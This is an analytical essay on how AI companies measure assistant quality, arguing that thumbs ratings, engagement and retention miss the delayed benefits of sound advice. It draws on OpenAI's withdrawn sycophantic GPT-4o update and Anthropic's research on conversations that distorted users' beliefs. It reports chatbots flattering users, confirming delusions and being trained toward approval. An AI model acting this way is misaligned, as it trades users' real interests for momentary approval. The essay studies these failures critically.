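# Delayed benefits of good advice and short-term satisfaction metrics in AI products

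## The value of advice and the metrics AI products record

Many people ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for advice about their health, money, jobs and relationships. To decide whether a change to an assistant is an improvement, the companies that make these products rely heavily on signals that arrive immediately or within a few weeks, such as how users rate a reply, how much they use the product and whether they come back. The benefits of advice tend to take longer to appear. For example, a warning about a bad loan may matter two years later, and if the borrower heeds it, the benefit is hard to see because the harm never happens.

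### How many people ask AI for advice

Estimates of how often people ask ChatGPT for advice depend on what counts as advice. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted about a million messages by topic and classed roughly 29% as "practical guidance". More than a third of these were tutoring or teaching, and the category also includes how-to questions and brainstorming. Only 1.9% of all messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Still, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 1.9% would be about 340 million messages a week. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (August 2026) still counted practical guidance among the leading uses.

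Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a narrower definition, counting only conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do in their personal lives. It found about 38,000 of these among 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, or 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

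Surveys count people instead of messages. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 20% of US adults use chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. That report and Pew's *Americans and AI* (2026) both draw on a February survey of 5,119 adults. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports Gallup's finding that 18% of the US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year got some from AI tools. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so about one adult in seven got some from AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of people who use AI systems regularly ask them for personal advice.

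### Sound advice and long-term benefit

Advice is sound if it is good for the person given what the adviser could have known at the time, whatever happens afterwards. Its long-term benefit is how much better the person's life goes, months or years later, than it would have gone without the advice. Soundness and long-term benefit usually occur together, but either can occur without the other.

One patient's result is weak evidence about the advice he got. Suppose a man of sixty has pain spreading from his chest down his left arm and asks whether he can leave it until morning. If an adviser tells him to sleep on it and the pain turns out to be a strained muscle, the advice was still bad, though it saved him a night in a waiting room. Sending him to hospital at once would be sound advice, even if he caught an infection there that kept him ill for months and made the long-term benefit negative.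 Over thousands of such patients, "go to hospital" saves lives, so sound advice raises long-term benefit on average.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) describes good advice for decisions less clear-cut than what to do about chest pain. The note, from a research organisation, proposes wording for the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. The assistant it describes asks clarifying questions when it lacks context and makes a recommendation when it has enough. It looks for options beyond the two the user has brought. It points out possible biases, describing them as ones anyone in the user's position would face. If the stakes are high, it asks whether the user should decide so quickly, alone, or with so little information. When it disagrees, it says so openly, gives its reason and moves on, because the decision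 belongs to the user.

One of the note's examples is a product manager at Monzo, a British bank, who feels "the itch" to do something else and perhaps start a company. The note's model answer outlines some options and then asks what is behind the itch. When the user says that their daily work has become monotonous and they want something more meaningful, the assistant warns against assuming that a start-up would fix this, since many founders also find their work monotonous. The note's author also put four such scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems often gave detailed analysis before they knew enough to be useful, though they did passably on the career question.

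The author spent a couple of days on this and calls the conclusions very tentative, so the list is one person's considered view, not a tested standard. It is practical, though, because almost everything on it is visible in the conversation, and an expert could check the transcript right away. This would be a process measure, which assesses the advice itself, whereas an outcome measure records what later happened to the person.

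### The signals companies collect

Companies mostly collect information about users' satisfaction instead. A satisfaction rating is a user's verdict on a reply or conversation, given at or near the time, such as a thumbs up or a score from 1 to 5. Claude's website has thumbs buttons under every reply, and pressing one shares the conversation with Anthropic. Few users of any chatbot rate replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot received a heart, which users can add by holding a finger on a message. A company can also infer satisfaction without asking. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to look for signs of pleasure or annoyance in the user's next message.

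Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in messages, minutes or sessions. The figures are available the same day, but they are ambiguous. A person may chat for an hour because the replies are good or because they keep missing the point. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company still cites record numbers of daily and weekly users as evidence of growth, as in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.

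Retention is the share of users who come back after a stated time, such as a day, a month or a year. OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to things they find useful. At Meta, Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. Early ratings modestly predicted retention. Users whose first-day heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning, equivalent to a change from a 50% chance to about 52%. Han and colleagues call retention a long-term measure, but theirs covers only the first two weeks.

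An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their metrics. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such tests as a late step before release, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI uses the results to help decide whether to launch the model.

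Ratings can also shape the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and the company trains a preference model, also called a reward model, to predict their choices. The preference model gives every reply a score. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

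where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The assistant then writes replies to a large set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A verdict that someone reached within minutes of reading a reply thus affects conversations with people who never gave one.

Han and colleagues took a similar approach but used heart reactions from users instead of paid raters. Their reward model learned from a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and whether the user gave it a heart. The data did not include anything that happened to the user the next day or later. The model predicted hearts very well, and its scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rates in live A/B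 tests. Training the chatbot hard to earn hearts raised them by 28% but lowered its helpfulness scores, and over-optimising could produce a chatbot that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Users may well respond the same way to advice against a plan they cherish.

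These signals are still useful because they cost little to collect, arrive before the next release, and number in the millions for a large product. They are also often accurate for obvious failures, such as code that won't run or a recipe with no oven temperature. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI said, without describing the method, that it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

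### A friend's restaurant

Suppose a user has $40,000 in savings, and a friend who is opening a restaurant wants all of it. Suppose also that a careful person who had read the business plan would estimate a 40% chance that the $40,000 becomes $70,000 and a 60% chance that it is all lost. Investing then leaves $28,000 on average, $12,000 less than leaving the money in the bank (ignoring interest), so the sound advice is not to invest. The user has half decided to invest. One assistant encourages them. Another advises against it and asks whether the friend would accept $5,000 instead, but the user decides it is all or nothing and keeps the money.

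| | Encouraging assistant, user invests | Cautious assistant, user stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, day 0 | Probably a thumbs up | Perhaps a thumbs down, more likely nothing |
| Retention, day 30 | Counts as retained; asks about leases and menus | Counts as retained if they open the app for any reason |
| Savings, month 18 | $70,000 (40% chance) or nothing (60%) | $40,000 |

On day 0 the rating reflects how the conversation felt to someone who was hoping for a yes. It can therefore reward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. Anthropic used a version of Claude to grade guidance conversations and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of those where the user did not push back and 18% of those where they did.

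Retention on day 30 has little to do with the quality of the advice. A user who has just bought into a restaurant has many new questions for an assistant, while one who hasn't may come back only for help with a cover letter. If anything, an assistant that encouraged the investment would score higher. Only the user's savings in month 18 reflect how their life has gone, and the company doesn't have that figure.

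### Delay, attribution, noise and invisible benefits

The company could try to collect data on later outcomes, but delay is an obvious obstacle. OpenAI released five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year. At that pace, the company would have updated the model that gave the advice seven times before the restaurant's fate was known. This delay explains the interest in surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for a later outcome.

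Waiting longer to measure an outcome would not show whether the advice caused it. A user might have $40,000 in the bank 18 months after an assistant urged caution about an investment, but the advice made no difference if they were never going to invest, or if a sister talked them out of it the same evening. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned also turning to other sources of support, and it acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. It proposes interviewing people afterwards, which would help, though people are not always good judges of what they would have done. An A/B test can measure the effect of advice on a group if the company records the right outcome, but it can't show the effect on any single user.

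Even if a company assigns users at random and waits for the results, variation in savings can hide the effect of the advice. Suppose 60% of users invest after talking to the encouraging assistant and 35% after talking to the cautious one. Average savings at month 18 would be $32,800 in the first group and $35,800 in the second, a gap of $3,000, while individual balances would range from zero to $70,000. The company would need about 1,030 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. If events unrelated to the restaurants, such as redundancies, births and inheritances, add variation with a standard deviation of $30,000, it would need about 2,600 in each group. All of these users must have asked much the same question and agreed to share their bank balance 18 months later. Hearts, by contrast, cost nothing to collect, and Han and colleagues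 ran at least a million prompts through each version in their test.

Some benefits of good advice never become visible to the person who receives them. The user who didn't invest in the friend's restaurant may lose touch with the friend, or the restaurant may never open without the $40,000. Either way, the user doesn't find out what they avoided. If the restaurant does open and thrives, they see $30,000 they could have made, and they may well blame the advice even though it was sound. A comparison of large groups could still show that fewer of the cautious assistant's users had lost their savings, even if no individual user could tell that the advice had saved theirs.

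This complicates hindsight ratings, which users give after seeing what followed from the advice. It also complicates the rule of thumb that Forethought suggests for an assistant deciding whether to challenge a user's framing: "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" The would-be restaurateur was annoyed on day 0, and eighteen months later may not know there is anything to be thankful for.

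## OpenAI's April 2025 ChatGPT update and the user feedback behind it

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had tested the update beforehand on a small number of users, who liked it. The company published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer post-mortem on 2 May. Employees later told journalists more about the tests.

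### How OpenAI trained the update

For each new version of the model, OpenAI starts with a model trained to predict text and trains it further on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies. OpenAI tries to reward replies that are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and it also considers whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals affect how the finished model behaves.

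OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the thumbs data had probably increased the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company did not say what its primary signal measures or how much weight it gave the thumbs data.

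### How a small reward for approval changes a model

A small extra reward can change a model a great deal because training applies it over and over. Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves only soggy cereal, and the model writes some candid replies and some flattering ones. The primary signal scores candid replies 0.60 and flattering ones 0.55. The thumbs signal scores them 0.40 and 0.85, since people enjoy hearing that their idea is good. (These numbers are invented.) If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, flattering replies lead by

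(1 − w)(0.55 − 0.60) + w(0.85 − 0.40) = 0.5w − 0.05

With a weight of 5%, flattering replies trail by 0.025. At 10% the two kinds tie, and at 15% flattering replies lead by 0.025.

In a simple version of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e raised to the power of that lead. A lead of 0.025 therefore increases the odds by about 2.5% per update, which nobody would notice. But the increases compound. If one reply in ten is flattering at the start, the share develops like this:

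| Updates | Flattering replies, thumbs weight 5% | Flattering replies, thumbs weight 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 3% | 28% |
| 100 | 1% | 58% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 94% |

The same arithmetic shows how two changes can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. With a thumbs weight of 8%, flattering replies trail by 0.010 and die out. Suppose the company then adds a third signal, such as one for up-to-date information, which scores both kinds of reply equally and takes 30 percentage points of weight from the primary signal. The primary signal's pull towards candour falls from 0.046 to 0.031, while the thumbs signal's pull towards flattery stays at 0.036. Flattering replies now lead by 0.005 and their share grows, because the third signal, though unrelated to flattery, weakened the signal that was restraining it.

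In practice, companies often penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which can stop the shift before it is complete. The effect can also spread to other subjects, because the same parameters produce all of the model's replies. A habit that earns thumbs-up ratings in conversations about café plans may also appear in conversations about medication or marriage.

### The tests before release

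None of the tests in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were already working on related issues such as emotional reliance. The update's results on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health.

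The update also did well in A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users, who preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

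OpenAI wrote in its post-mortems that users liked the model, but did not mention that they returned more often. Neither the company nor the newspaper gave the size of the difference, the number of users or the length of the test, so it is unclear whether the extra visits would have continued for months. Still, the result matters because a company might hope that retention would correct for misleading ratings, and here both favoured the version that OpenAI soon withdrew. This isn't very surprising, since a person who enjoys being agreed with has reason to click the thumbs up and to come back.

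The last check was OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was off. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some had felt the behaviour was "slightly off", but three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

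Before releasing the update, OpenAI had a favourable measurement of what users liked and an unfavourable judgement from people who had read the model's replies. That judgement was a crude process measure that had no scoring scheme and relied heavily on taste, but it was right. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users and later called this "the wrong call".

### Release and rollback

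OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of its flattery. One jokingly asked about a soggy cereal café, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Fortune described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and ChatGPT responded with enthusiastic encouragement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

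So users' immediate reactions helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. One likely reason is that people enjoy a compliment until they see screenshots of everyone else getting the same one. But such reactions expose only flattery that is blatant enough to be funny. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

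GPT-4o's agreeableness had older causes than the new thumbs signal. The Wall Street Journal described them in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the answers. Employees called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. The method also increased daily users by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could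 make the model unsafe.

### What OpenAI promised to measure

In its first post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its methods "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it made more specific commitments to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. Outsiders can check at least some of these commitments, and all of them concern the quality of replies.

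Neither post-mortem defines long-term satisfaction or gives a time span, survey question or figure for it. In an August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". That is a sensible aim for a user who wants to format a spreadsheet, but an assistant could achieve it for the would-be restaurateur, who came for encouragement, by giving bad advice.

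The August statement also says that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe "for the long haul". The HH test, from OpenAI's own product, is a counterexample to the company's view that people return to what they find useful, though that view may be true on average. Retention over much longer periods might be more informative, and Google's advertising experiments are relevant to that possibility. The statement ends with a qualitative test of whether OpenAI's staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

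Altman came closest to a definition a few days later. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, he wrote that OpenAI would be proud if people were getting good advice, moving towards their own goals, and "their life satisfaction is increasing over years". He said it would be bad if they felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were unknowingly moving away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it". In the fuller transcription in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), he added that heavy use would be fine in the first case, and that it would also be bad if a user wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to.

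Altman's description is close to long-term benefit, and OpenAI could try to measure it. It could ask a random sample of users about their life satisfaction every year and compare their answers with those of similar people who had used another version of ChatGPT or had not used it at all. No such study appears in the company's statements on the subject or in the later press reports on its metrics.

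OpenAI has instead reported progress on the replies. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, from October 2026, reports the company's claim that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. More than 80 licensed experts helped design a newer test of whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. The article also mentions two outside studies that found newer models safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusions. These process measures are much better than nothing. A company can run them before release, and one might well have stopped HH.

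They have not settled the matter, though. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and, in a new conversation, that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT began its first reply by agreeing with part of the claim and its second with "Broadly, yes". This was one of five informal tests, and the model pushed back in several. The result shows that mild agreeableness is hard to spot within a single conversation, but it is weak evidence of anything more.

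Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) summarises a late November 2026 New York Times account of an internal OpenAI document, which an employee gave to the newspaper. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, and almost half of these concerned conflicts with other people. This implies that around 7% of conversations were about such conflicts, well above the 1.9% of messages that Chatterji and colleagues classed as relationships and personal reflection, although the units and definitions differ. According to the document, ChatGPT's relationship advice could make things worse. The model could inflame users' emotions, analyse situations without enough context, and give firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner's love will return. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had developed a test of difficult relationship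 questions with mental-health experts. Infobae notes that the figures do not show whether the conversations led to decisions in users' lives.

### User signals after the rollback

OpenAI says it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not influence later models too much. It kept using the feedback, and the pressure to attract users soon grew. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

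On 1 December, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo about competition from Google. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he wanted to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents to improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues found that he also asked for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena. They write that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now benefit from using them. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

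Altman's position could be right. In the café example, a 5% weight on thumbs ratings does no harm, and user feedback catches obvious failures. However, the safe limit depends on every other signal, and OpenAI has not published the signal weights. Outsiders have to rely on tests of the finished model, which can detect sycophancy but not its effect on people's lives.

Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to want people to keep using ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that ads would not influence answers and stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The ad trial began on 9 February. By 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Outside estimates of usage are consistent with that statement about time spent. Digiday's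 *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* cites estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia that daily time per active user fell from 25.2 minutes on 2 March to 20.6 minutes on 11 May. The decline might mean that ChatGPT was helping people faster or that they liked it less, and the data don't link the decline to ads.

A promise about time spent also leaves out other kinds of engagement, so a company can keep it and still train a model that brings people back every day. OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), and was still struggling with subscriber losses.

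Meanwhile, OpenAI is helping advertisers measure what happens after a conversation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes tools that let businesses send data on purchases and other results back to the ad system. OpenAI is also piloting geographical incrementality tests, which typically show ads in some regions, withhold them in others and compare sales. This addresses the attribution problem by estimating how many purchases would have happened anyway. Advice is harder to study this way because an improvement in someone's life, unlike a purchase, isn't recorded as a single event. But a company that can test whether an ad in a conversation led to a subscription could also test whether a change to its financial advice left people with less debt, if enough users agreed to share the information.

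### The protests over GPT-4o and the objection from paternalism

Many users were distressed when OpenAI removed GPT-4o on releasing GPT-5 in August 2025. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts in Japanese and English from 8 and 9 August and found that people often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Altman said GPT-4o would return, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

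OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement. Fortune (2026) reports that during a live podcast interview with Altman, a host said thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. OpenAI's official reason was declining use, with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand because people on the free tier couldn't choose the model. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also retired it because officials had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

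The protesters had a serious argument. They had used both models and preferred the old one, and they were mostly describing their own lives, which they knew far better than OpenAI did. One user told Altman that the strength of people's bonds with GPT-4o should count as "a measure of success". Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said the model had talked him out of suicide. If a company can dismiss such testimony on the grounds that it knows what is good for people, "long-term benefit" could become an excuse for ignoring any preference it finds inconvenient or legally risky. Some OpenAI employees made a similar argument in 2020, during a dispute over companion chatbots that other firms built on its technology, when they said adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

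Preferring a reply is different from preferring its consequences. Someone planning to open a restaurant may like an encouraging assistant more, but they also want to keep their savings if the business plan is poor, so telling them it is poor serves a goal they already have. Altman allowed for this when he said that OpenAI would "treat adult users like adults" and that this would sometimes include pushing back so that they get "what they really want", as quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*. The phrase "really want" is easy to abuse, so users should control the test of what they really want. The simplest test is to ask them, beforehand or once they know the results, whether they would prefer the candid reply. Anthropic's data on how people rated conversations before and after acting on them give some evidence of how often those judgments change.

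Respect for users' choices is also a weak reason to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who clicks thumbs up approves of one reply, but the click helps train the default model for hundreds of millions of people. The user has not asked for a more flattering assistant, for themselves or for everyone else. A setting that each user can change respects autonomy better. OpenAI now offers a choice of personalities, so people who want a warm tone can have it, and the company can still refuse to reward the model for endorsing a bad loan.

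The case for overriding people's preferences is strongest when their judgement is impaired, and people who believe that a chatbot is a god are in a poor position to consent to using it more. By February 2026 the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. A California judge had also decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing. Altman said in October 2025 that some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". But OpenAI and others dispute the extent to which chatbots cause such illness, and collected cases cannot show how common it is.

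None of this rebuts Estrella, or a healthy adult who knows that GPT-4o flatters, enjoys it, and says that life is better with it. Their testimony is evidence of benefit, and OpenAI has published nothing on later outcomes that outweighs it. But the testimony has the same weakness as the lawsuits, because people whose lives the model changed greatly are the most likely to speak up. OpenAI could have learned more by asking subscribers to volunteer for a study, letting a random half of them keep GPT-4o for another six months, and then asking both groups how they were doing. Given what its officials reportedly believed about the model's dangers, OpenAI would have had to exclude people at risk, so it would have learned least about the users it was most worried about.

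## How users rated Claude conversations before and after acting on them

Users who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update judged its replies soon after reading them. Ratings can look different once people have acted on a chatbot's advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that could mislead them. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, often with regret, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. The study compared different conversations and didn't track individual users' ratings over time.

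### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors are at the University of Toronto. They looked for three kinds of distortion, which they explain with the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Claude might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species. It might distort their value judgement by leading them to rank the local economy above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. It might distort their action if they are short of time and let it draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their position.

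The researchers graded the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the grade depends on Claude's replies. For example, it is moderate if Claude validates a questionable belief and severe if Claude confirms a delusion or makes information up. For value judgements and actions, the grade depends more on the user. It is moderate if the user regularly asks Claude whether they are a good person or leaves significant decisions to it.

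These grades describe only the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next. Where that potential was moderate or severe, the researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user reporting that they had acted on a false belief or writing "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest. Over 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This test is lenient because it counts a mix-up between mild and moderate as agreement.

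Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases were more common when people asked for personal advice. Together they made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness, but less than 1% of those on software development.

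Roughly 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs of actual distortion in users' beliefs, and roughly 270 (0.018%) showed signs of it in their actions. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements in this sample. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since someone who regrets a decision may never return to the chat to say so.

### How the ratings compared

Anthropic keeps conversations for longer if users have rated them, so Sharma and colleagues could study more than 500,000 rated conversations from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They calculated the share of thumbs-up ratings for each category and compared it with the share for the whole sample.

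| Rated conversations | Share of thumbs up compared with the whole sample |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for distortion | Higher, for all three kinds |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | Substantially lower |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't their own | Substantially lower |

The first row doesn't show that people like being misled. A man who keeps asking Claude how to word messages to his estranged brother may be handing over significant decisions and still be right to be pleased with the help. Sharma and colleagues' closer analysis of action distortion covered 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. About 270 conversations showed signs of actual distortion. Even if all of them were in that set, they would make up only about 2% of it, and nobody knows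 how the advice turned out in the rest.

The grading is also skewed towards satisfied users. Someone who dislikes Claude's verdicts on their marriage will probably stop asking for them, so the conversation may never be graded moderate. The researchers checked whether the subject of the conversation explained the high ratings and found the same pattern in every domain. But they couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which isn't always bad.

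The low ratings in the last two rows are partly circular, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these cases. People who tell a chatbot "you made me do stupid things" are likely to rate it badly. Someone who was glad they sent a message Claude drafted wouldn't appear in these rows. The data therefore can't show how often people who act on Claude's advice regret it, but they do show that a satisfaction rating can reflect a bad result if the result comes soon enough and the user blames the advice.

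About 50 users in the December sample had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude wrote or coached them to write. Many were soon rejected or blocked, or found that the conflict had got worse. "I regretted it instantly" was a typical reaction, and some felt that the words had not been theirs. Unlike most things people ask advice about, a text message may get an answer within the hour, while the chat is still open.

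Another group of about 50 users had adopted false beliefs. Some thought the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, or that people who had died were alive and stalking them. They told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes". Users in this group cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages and ended relationships. The consequences included financial losses, legal trouble and isolation. Most still held the belief at the end of the conversation. A company that relied on their ratings would conclude that these conversations had gone better than average.

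Self-selection affects all of these comparisons, since every rating came from someone who chose to give one. The people who return to an old chat to complain may be the angriest, so their ratings may be lower than those most people with regrets would give. But many others with regrets never return, so the ratings would understate how common regret is.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The researchers can't attribute the rise to a single cause. One possibility they mention is that as models improve, fewer people send feedback about basic failures, so conversations like these make up a larger share of those rated. If so, more of a company's ratings would come from the conversations in which users are least able to judge the advice.

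### When advice changes the user's later verdict

It is tempting to think that a company could fix misleading ratings by waiting and asking again. A later verdict corrects an early one only if the user has found out that the advice was bad. Suppose that 80% of all ratings are thumbs up. Suppose also that some bad advice gets a thumbs up from 88% of the people who still believe in it and from 40% of those who have found out. (These numbers are invented.) If a share d of the recipients has found out, the advice gets a hindsight approval of

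88% − 48% × d

and this falls below 80% only if more than one recipient in six has found out.

Later ratings expose some bad advice but miss some that does more harm. When Claude advises sending a needy text to a former partner, 60% of those who send it realise their mistake within a week, and the advice's hindsight approval falls to about 59%. Wrongly agreeing that a user's sister is plotting to take their inheritance is usually more harmful, since the user may lose a sister rather than send an embarrassing text. Yet if only 5% of the people who receive this reply ever realise it was wrong, its hindsight approval is about 86%, which is above average.

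The value of d also depends on the advice itself. The user who stayed out of the friend's restaurant couldn't judge the advice later because they had no evidence of what would have happened otherwise. The user who suspects their sister has plenty of evidence, but Claude has affected how they interpret it. If the accusation hurts her and she stops calling, the user may take her silence as proof of guilt. Sharma and colleagues describe severe cases in which people's theories had become unfalsifiable, so that everything that happened seemed to confirm them. Because this kind of advice distorts the judgement users need to assess it, a longer wait may only make them more certain.

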